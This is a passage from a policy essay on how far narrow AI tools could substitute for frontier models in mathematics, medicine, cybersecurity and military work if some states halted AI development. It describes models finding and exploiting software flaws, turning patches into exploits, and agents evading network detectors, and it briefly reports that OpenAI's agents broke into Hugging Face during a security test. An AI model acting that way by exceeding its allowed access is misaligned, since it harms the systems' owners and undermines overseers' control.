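Mathematics also had strong specialised systems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system from 2024, searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together with AlphaGeometry, which handled geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 DeepMind instead entered a general-purpose model, Gemini Deep Think, according to GDN Online. The model read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35. An experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), though former medallists, rather than the olympiad's officials, graded its answers.

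Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, combined a general model with two versions of it that they had trained for olympiad mathematics. The three models wrote, checked and refined proofs for the 2026 olympiad problems, and the system scored 30, exactly the gold threshold. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five general models on the same six problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved them all. The two teams graded differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

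The same tests are a good guide to how far a frozen model could improve. The researchers ran the models in their makers' own agent software and in AutoFyn, a program that organises a model's work on long problems. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, crossing the gold threshold with no change to the model. But none of the 18 runs by weaker models, across both kinds of software, solved Problem 3. A halting state could therefore gain a lot from better software around an old model, if the treaty allowed it, but some problems might still be out of reach.

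Specialised provers have also kept improving. AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard American university contest, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). But general models can now do most of this work without special training. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free proof-writing service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model that anyone can download. The service proved 670 of 672 problems in a collection of past Putnam questions. According to Aarhus University, the strongest mathematical systems are typically agent software built on frontier general models, whether they write Lean or ordinary prose. More elaborate systems can still save money. *Eureka* notes that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that a basic loop of writing and checking solved the same nine but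 cost more on the hardest.

General models have overtaken specialists in mathematics and programming, probably because problems in these fields are expressed in words and symbols and take many steps of reasoning to solve. Practice at one kind of reasoning seems to help with others, and a model trained on most of mathematics can try many methods. General models have not been shown to overtake specialists in protein structure, where a model performs one very difficult calculation and training on text would do little to improve it.

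### The Navier–Stokes problem

People who set contest problems know the answers and choose problems that a good student can solve in a few hours. The Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, had been open for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast weather. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer.

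OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found one. On 1 September 2026, its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to construct a flow that doesn't. The staff also assigned easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents answered that question in about 50 hours.

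The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, where a computer check confirmed it. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex, which stretches and tightens until its speed becomes infinite while its energy stays finite.

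The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Almost any government could afford that, but a state observing the halt would not have the model.

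Mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several related problems, including a version of Euler with an outside force. They had used models from several companies, including OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from this work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public. The company can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it thinks this unlikely.

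Both teams also relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation can be written as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force. The strategy starts with a flow that solves the equation and adds a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more violent but requires only a slight change in the force. It then adds ever finer corrections without end. In the limit the flow becomes singular, and the hard part is to keep f smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa got a singular flow with a rough force, and the AI-assisted teams found ways to make the force smooth.

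Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether scientists can safely use a leading laboratory's tools on unpublished work. This matters to halting states because their scientists would want to rent the rival's models if those were the best, and the rival might then learn what they were working on.

A narrow theorem prover could have proved many of the smaller steps if given precise statements, and it might have done much of the 17 hours of translation into Lean. It couldn't have decided to try Euler as a warm-up, or read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and worked out what to change. OpenAI's staff made some of those decisions, so a halting state's mathematicians could too, but they would then have to find the construction with whatever older agents they had.

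Other narrow systems can suggest where to look. Around the time of OpenAI's announcement, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar published a promising candidate for a singular Euler flow with no outside force, found with a neural network built for equations of this kind. Tao (2026) commented on Mastodon that a rigorous proof was still missing and might take enormous effort. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily to finish a proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force. They built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one exists nearby (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A narrow system could do the numerical search in a project like this, but people or general models would have to supply most of the proof.

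Missing the Navier–Stokes proof would have made almost no practical difference to a halting state. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that an answer would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because engineers already know what their simulations can and can't do. The speed at which the ability appeared should worry a halting state. In February 2026 DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records. In April Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still found no single result that was a "world-beating breakthrough". A state that froze its models that month would have been five months behind when the proof appeared.

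### Agents guided by a mathematician

In December 2026 DeepMind published a result that depended more openly on cooperation between agents and a mathematician. Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in some larger number systems called quadratic fields. Each field has a class group, which measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of these groups. They predicted, for example, that the class group of an imaginary quadratic field contains, on average, exactly two elements for which five copies add up to the identity (the group's version of zero), counting the identity itself. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for three copies in 1971, but for five they couldn't even show that the average was finite.

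DeepMind's agent system Cogentic, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, proved the prediction for five under the guidance of the number theorist Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reported. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes how the system works. A coordinating program divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate agents write proofs. Reviewing agents treat every step as wrong until it is proved. The system records verified steps and dead ends, and the coordinator isn't allowed to guess the answer or favour one approach.

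Cogentic first showed that the average was finite. The researchers then pushed it towards the exact value, which it found in two more steps. Its main trick was to take an element x with 5x = 0 and define y = 2x. Since 4x = −x, we get 2y = −x, so two simple relations replace the original one. This turned a problem of degree five into two linked problems of degree three, a kind mathematicians already understood. The system then used ideas about flows on spaces of lattices, which rarely appear in this part of number theory, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*.

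Pagano studied the finished proof and worked out its main idea. He generalised it to every odd prime and gave this framework to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and write a second paper, 70 pages long. Another DeepMind agent improved the best known bound for seven. The agents connected two distant fields, which people often consider the most human part of research, and Pagano recognised how widely the idea applied.

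A halting state with good mathematicians and pre-halt agents could work this way for years. How long it would stay competitive depends on whether people like Pagano continue to add much. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Cogentic produced six papers in one day with no human involvement after the initial prompt.

### From predictions to research programmes

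AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. To run a research programme, someone also has to choose the question, decide which experiments would settle it, notice when a result looks odd and know which other field might explain it. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, writes about using AI on the hardest "root node" bottlenecks in science, the problems that hold up many others. Protein structure was one of these. DeepMind could build a narrow system for it because people had identified the problem decades earlier, collected the measured structures in a public database and set up a contest to test predictions.

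General agents can now do part of that earlier work, at least in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported in April that in some cases AI systems form a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with little human help. But people still chose the targets in the Navier–Stokes and Cohen–Lenstra work. Mathematics is also unusually easy for an agent because ideas can be tested by computer, without a laboratory. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about biology, where a poor choice of experiment may waste six months.

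Some general agents already call specialised tools. DeepMind's general research system for mathematics, for example, uses AlphaProof to verify proofs and AlphaEvolve to search for better algorithms. AI Beat (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 19 per cent of a set of hard problems by itself and 48 per cent as part of this system. AI Beat credits the gain to agents that work in parallel, review each other's work and refine their answers, but the figures don't show how much the specialised tools contributed.

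Halting states could build a similar system around a pre-halt model, if their treaty allowed it, and the rival could build one around a newer model. The two sides might then stay about equal in fields that mainly need good predictions, such as weather forecasting. The rival would pull ahead in fields where the difficulty is knowing what to predict or how to use the prediction.

### Laboratories and field trials

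Cogentic could test a proof by computer, but a new drug has to be tested in people. A new drug typically takes about ten years to reach patients, and around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Suppose finding the molecule takes three of the ten years. An AI that found it instantly would still leave seven years of safety tests and trials, for both the rival and the halting states.

The rival could gain more by choosing better candidates. If two drugs in ten succeeded instead of one, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many treatments. Halting states could do this too, using narrow models that predict whether a molecule is poisonous or how the body will break it down. These models would have less to learn from than AlphaFold did, because a failed trial often shows only that a drug didn't work, and companies keep many of their results private. Better general agents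 might help the rival here by using scattered papers and patient records to work out why earlier drugs failed.

Other fields have their own delays. A plant breeder gets one or two harvests a year, and an aircraft maker has to bend a new alloy millions of times before using it in a wing. A navy has to test a new submarine sensor at sea in different seasons. Simulations can reduce the number of tests, but someone has to check them against real measurements first. Both sides could also run more tests at once by building robotic laboratories.

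## Can narrow tools defend against a rival's cyber agents?

A rival that trained a model able to break into power companies could use it the same day and run thousands of copies. Advances in farming or medicine take longer because they have to wait for harvests or clinical trials. The halting states might therefore feel a gap in AI sooner in cybersecurity than in almost any science.

Most attacks on software begin with a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend. The attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw. The defender needs a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the flaw. An attacker only has to find the flaw and prove that it can be exploited, but a defender also has to write the patch and install it on every machine that runs the program.

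### Finding flaws

For years the main narrow tool for finding software flaws has been the fuzzer, which feeds a program millions of partly random inputs and waits for it to crash. A second tool, the sanitizer, detects when the program reads or writes memory in the wrong place. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits sanitizers with perfectly separating real memory bugs from imagined ones. It reports that Anthropic once sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that a Claude model had found, and all of them proved real.

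But a fuzzer finds only the flaws that its test inputs happen to trigger. FFmpeg, which handles video for nearly every major service, had a flaw that went undetected for 16 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. It fails only when FFmpeg processes a kind of video frame that no ordinary file contains. Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found the flaw. Mythos typically reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to check.

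DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has held two contests for automatic defence, one before language models and one after. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, machines found, exploited and patched flaws with fuzzing and similar methods, but only in simplified programs on a computer system built for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software, including one program with 4.9 million lines of code. Its seven finalist systems worked for about 143 hours without human help.

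DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent.

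These systems depended on general language models. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), explains that the organisers cut the systems off from the internet but let them call approved commercial models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports 1.9 million such calls. The calls accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 the teams spent, so most of the money went on ordinary computing, such as running fuzzers.

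*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of all seven systems. Six used language models to write starting inputs for their fuzzers, and six had the models look for flaws directly. The two teams that relied on fuzzing alone to prove flaws came sixth and seventh, but the teams differed in many other ways, so the ranking is only weak evidence against that approach. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, avoided the most powerful reasoning models and used cheaper models where older tools fell short. A halting state that kept its pre-halt models could build all of this today, while a state with only narrow systems would have only the fuzzers.

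### Can cheaper models find the same flaws?

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and restricted access because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could fix their systems first. In June it added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

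It isn't clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tracked 21 notable organisations and found that the number of serious flaws they published was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. At Mozilla, it led to 271 fixes in one version of Firefox. The Firefox result is probably closer to what Mythos would find in most large programs, because curl is much smaller than a browser and unusually well audited.

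A halting state has much less to fear if cheap old models can find the flaws that Mythos found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight spotted the easier one, in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Only one fully worked out the harder flaw, a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD. Fort concludes that a good system around the model matters more than the model itself, and that many adequate models will find more flaws than one brilliant model.

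However, Fort had told the models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that Fort's question about the harder flaw mentioned the part of the arithmetic that goes wrong. Another security company, Semgrep, gave several models only the right file and asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none found either flaw. Fort reports that only one of the six models he showed the repaired FreeBSD code reliably recognised that it was safe. He says his tests don't show small models finding and exploiting these flaws from start to finish.

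AISLE's record with real software is better evidence for Fort's view than his experiment is. Its system found all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The company used models from several developers and says that Anthropic's weren't consistently the best. A halting state could copy this approach because it depends more on chips and security experts than on new models.

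But seven of the eight models Fort tested on these flaws are general language models. The eighth, Codestral, is a language model specialised for programming, and it did badly on the harder flaw. The model that both solved the harder problem and recognised the repaired code, gpt-oss-120b, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. Under their treaty, a halting state could keep using it but could not train a replacement from scratch.

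IBM trained a family of small language models on security work, and AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that they match or beat the largest general models on security benchmarks. They came first and second at matching flaw reports to the right type of weakness. That task is useful for sorting a long list of reports, but it is easier than finding an unknown flaw in five million lines of code. A halting state could train many specialized models like these. Under the treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP, it could train a pre-halt model with 20 billion parameters, the size of IBM's largest, on about 800 billion more tokens.

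### From a flaw to an attack

The newest general models have improved most at proving that a flaw is exploitable. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to exploit flaws in an older version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos, the newer model, succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

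Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking abilities came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If so, a rival that only set out to improve its AI's programming would also improve its hacking. Their account also suggests that a halting state couldn't easily get the same skill by training a narrow tool. Pruet and colleagues had written two months earlier that specialised functions were giving way to more general systems.

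This is a company's account of its own product, but it is consistent with a test by the security firm XBOW, which the essay on Mythos describes. Mythos beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a wide margin when both had to reason from a website's code without probing the live site. But breaking software is close to writing it, so the improvement doesn't show that general training brings similar gains in fields far from programming.

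The size of Mythos's leap in cyber capability is fairly well established. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Mythos a step up from earlier models and observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks.

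Defenders also want models that can build exploits, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from chasing false alarms. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter may be Mythos's main practical advantages for defenders.

### Better versions of old tools

General agents can also improve the narrow tools that both sides already have. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Programs for doing this have existed for decades, and the public record had stood at 829 bits (250 digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with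 Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

A narrow-only state would have had the same factoring software but needed expert programmers to adapt it. A state with pre-halt agents could have done what Lu and Weis did. A rival's later agents will presumably find further savings in this tool and in fuzzers.

Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Longer keys are an established and easy fix, and most websites moved to 2,048 bits more than ten years ago. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as factoring a 1,024-bit one. Software tuning won't overcome a factor of a billion, but a new mathematical method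 might, and general agents are starting to find such methods for attacking other cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

### Writing and installing patches

AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them. The table shows how many flaws Anthropic's models had found in open-source software over the previous year, as published on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

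| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that proved real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that maintainers received, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed only about one reported flaw in eight, though Anthropic may have missed some of the patches. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some asked the company to send its reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, although the systems in DARPA's contest wrote patches in 45 minutes. Most of the delay seems to come from people checking the work and finding time for it. Companies that fix their own code move faster. They patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a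 publicly available model that is weaker than Mythos.

A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and build an exploit for everyone who hasn't updated yet. This used to take experts weeks. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft had issued the fix. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built exploits for eight of them in about 12 hours. The first took less than an hour, and Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the repaired version. The test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, so a complete attack would have needed more work.

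Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code. Mythos built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft's automatic service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled devices.

At this stage, a rival's lead in AI may add little to its attacks. If installing a patch takes a week, it hardly matters whether the attacker needs an hour or a minute to build the exploit. Halting states would gain most from installing patches faster, which depends more on ordinary software and firm rules than on capable AI. Mozilla has already moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Hospitals and factories will find it harder to speed up, because many of their devices accept updates only at fixed times or not at all. They can keep such devices off the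 public internet and be ready to run them by hand.

Narrow detectors can also watch a network for signs of an intruder. It is uncertain how well they would work against a capable agent, because an agent can try to make its behaviour look normal. Only one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined explicitly measures defence, by testing how well models write rules for detecting attacks. General models may have an advantage in detection, since many attacks rely on fooling people. Anthropic says that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

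### Proving that a program is safe

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and a cleverer attacker may find the next one, while formal verification removes whole classes of flaws at once. An engineer states a property, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, and then proves mathematically that the code has it for every possible input. A small, simple program checks each step of the proof.

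Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). One of the proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

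The proof checker is a very narrow tool, and a general model that already exists writes the proofs. Aguirre wanted the US government to fund tools that rewrite software into provably secure form, and a halting state could start on this with the models it had before the halt. Proofs have a great advantage over patches for a state that expects to fall behind, because a correct proof, such as one showing that a program has no memory errors, remains correct no matter how capable the attacker's model becomes.

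But the protection covers only what has been proved. The memory-error proof applies to particular test programs and to inputs of limited size. It wouldn't help if the chip misbehaved or an employee gave away a password. People also have to decide which properties matter, and an attacker will look for one they missed. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software, and many of the proofs cover only part of what a library does.

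### Who gets there first?

Scher and colleagues accept that hardening all critical computer systems may eventually be possible. But they expect a period before then when some AI systems can carry out attacks and others haven't finished the hardening. During that period, a state could lose its power grid or have its weapons designs stolen, even if its defenses were sure to win in the long run.

Carlini and colleagues are much more optimistic, but they also think that attackers may do better at first and that powerful models will favour defenders "eventually", as fuzzers did. The two groups mainly disagree about how much harm attackers could do in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues are thinking of models like Mythos, whereas Scher and colleagues are thinking of superintelligence, which might attack in ways that nobody has prepared for.

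The best answer to MIRI is for the halting states to start hardening their software while they probably still have the best models in the world. They could use the chips that now train new models to repair old code. Scher and colleagues estimate that their lead would last about six months if the US stopped alone and perhaps two years if China stopped too.

Maintainers are fixing flaws too slowly to finish in either two years or six months. Anthropic counts 629 patches, and even if maintainers made all of them after Mythos appeared in April, they would need about four more years at that rate to fix the flaws already reported to them. They would have to work twice as fast to finish in two years, and eight times as fast to finish in six months. About 28,000 more possible flaws were still waiting to be reviewed or reported. But a government that feared a rival could pay maintainers, lend them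 agents and require companies to install patches quickly. Companies have fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which shows that the work can go much faster. The government would have to control its own agents carefully, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test.

Defenders already plan around a known lag between the best closed models and open ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A company with access to the best closed model can therefore expect criminals to have something similar in about half a year. Late in October, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3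 had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

In a halt, the defenders would eventually fall behind the rival, and the gap would keep growing. Open models, by contrast, stay about half a year behind the leading models because their developers keep training new ones. Two years after the rival took the lead, a defending state might not know what attacks were possible. Its best protection would be measures that don't depend on predicting the attacker, such as verified code, longer keys and offline backups. Its ordinary business software would be most exposed, because it is too large and changes too often for anyone to prove much about it.

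Early hardening works less well against biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues give as a possible example of a technology too hard to defend against. A software patch costs nothing to copy and can reach a billion machines in a week, but a vaccine has to be tested for safety, manufactured and injected. Narrow AI could speed up vaccine design and help spot an outbreak early. Halting states could also stockpile masks and improve ventilation in public buildings, which would help against many airborne diseases without anyone having to predict which one will come. A rival government has some reason not to release a contagious disease, because it might spread back to its own people, but a terrorist group with access to the rival's models might not care.

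## How much of military power depends on general AI?

An army has to find targets, hit them, supply its own units and decide where to fight. States that halt could do some of this work very well with narrow AI. The table gives a rough judgement for seven kinds of military work.

| Military work | Are narrow systems enough? |
| --- | --- |
| Sensing and target recognition | Yes, for familiar kinds of target |
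| Weapon guidance | Yes |
| Air combat | Probably at short range, but unproven at long range |
| Logistics | Mostly, once the data are in order |
| Intelligence analysis | For single sources, less so for combining them |
| Campaign planning | For parts of a plan |
| Weapons design | For well-defined parts of a design |

### Finding and hitting targets

Much of the evidence on guidance comes from Ukraine. Pilots there steer most attack drones by radio, and both armies jam the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way even if the signal drops.

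*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones that can steer themselves. A unit can therefore destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The report draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers, who have products to sell, and it assumes that a drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target. It also puts the improvement at three to four times, which is less than most of those percentages imply. Even a threefold improvement is large, though, given that it comes from a cheap chip and some software.

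The models are tiny because they have to run on the drone. Training one on 100,000 pictures, each shown 100 times at 30 billion operations per showing, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about 1/30,000 of the level at which monitoring would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. States observing the halt could keep building these systems without seeking permission.

Countries relying on tool AI would also have to build enough AI-guided drones. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, but it built nearly 2 million drones that year. If a guided drone hits four times as often as an ordinary one, 10,000 of them would raise total hits by about 1.5 per cent. If half of all drones had guidance, there would be 2.5 times as many hits as with none. In March, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that Ukraine wanted half of its drones to have guidance within the year.

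It isn't clear how close Ukraine came to fully autonomous drones. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still remotely controlled most drones at the front. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who says drones now have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance.

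Narrow models also help armies find targets. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images it collects in one day, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In Maven, the US military's main targeting software, vision models draw boxes around likely targets in satellite and drone video, and analysts check them. The enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys, so these models need repeated retraining on new images from the battlefield.

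### Air combat

In May 2024 an AI flew the US Air Force secretary in a one-off experimental F-16 at more than 550 miles an hour as it chased a jet with a human pilot (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was now flying a standard F-16 fitted with a special kit, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take over using a switch.

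*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in August that the experimental X-62 jet had made 27 interceptions by itself over eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find its targets. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft, had also flown alongside F-35 fighters by September, but its maker was still working towards a real demonstration of the two fighting as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*).

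DARPA's agent acts by itself, but it is narrow because it only flies a fighter. Such systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The next step is combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can see only on their sensors. James Valpiani, who ran the DARPA programme, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war. Neither narrow nor general systems have yet proved themselves in that kind of fighting.

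### Targeting, supply and planning

CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* (August 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In Maven's best-known result, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of the targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. The comparison somewhat overstates Maven's advantage because the smaller team was working in an exercise rather than a war.

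Much of the saving probably came from ordinary software. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that collected the data instantly could make them about 33 times faster, even if the analysis took as long as before. A state observing the halt could use such software under any of the proposals.

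The US has since used Maven in its 2026 campaign against Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). One building hit on the first day was a school on a former military site, where Iran says 168 children died. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance, so Maven's role in that strike is unclear. But a staff that handles ten times as many targets has less time to check whether each one is out of date.

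Narrow systems also look well suited to military supply. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) describe how an army gets ammunition to its guns. Planners forecast how much each unit will fire, find out what it has left, draw up an order and choose a route for the trucks. Delivery companies already use software to choose routes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think that software could shorten the 72 hours that the US takes to plan a day of air strikes, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. In both cases they find that the main obstacle is getting the data, because much of it is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

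There is less evidence about planning whole campaigns. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, says Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya, which cites The Economist. His claim doesn't show that the plan was any better.

### What general models have added

Specialised software can already do a good deal of intelligence work. Ukraine has one system that detects enemy activity by sound and another that searches group chats and intercepted Russian messages. CSIS reports that AI has replaced 99 per cent of the human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis. A general model is more useful when an analyst must combine an intercepted message with a satellite picture and a report from last month, then guess what the enemy intends.

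Maven has included general language models for some time, and until 2026 it relied on Anthropic's Claude. Officers can question these models in ordinary language, give them documents, or have them look for patterns in thousands of detections. Journalists reported that American forces used Claude through Maven against Iran, and through another system in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

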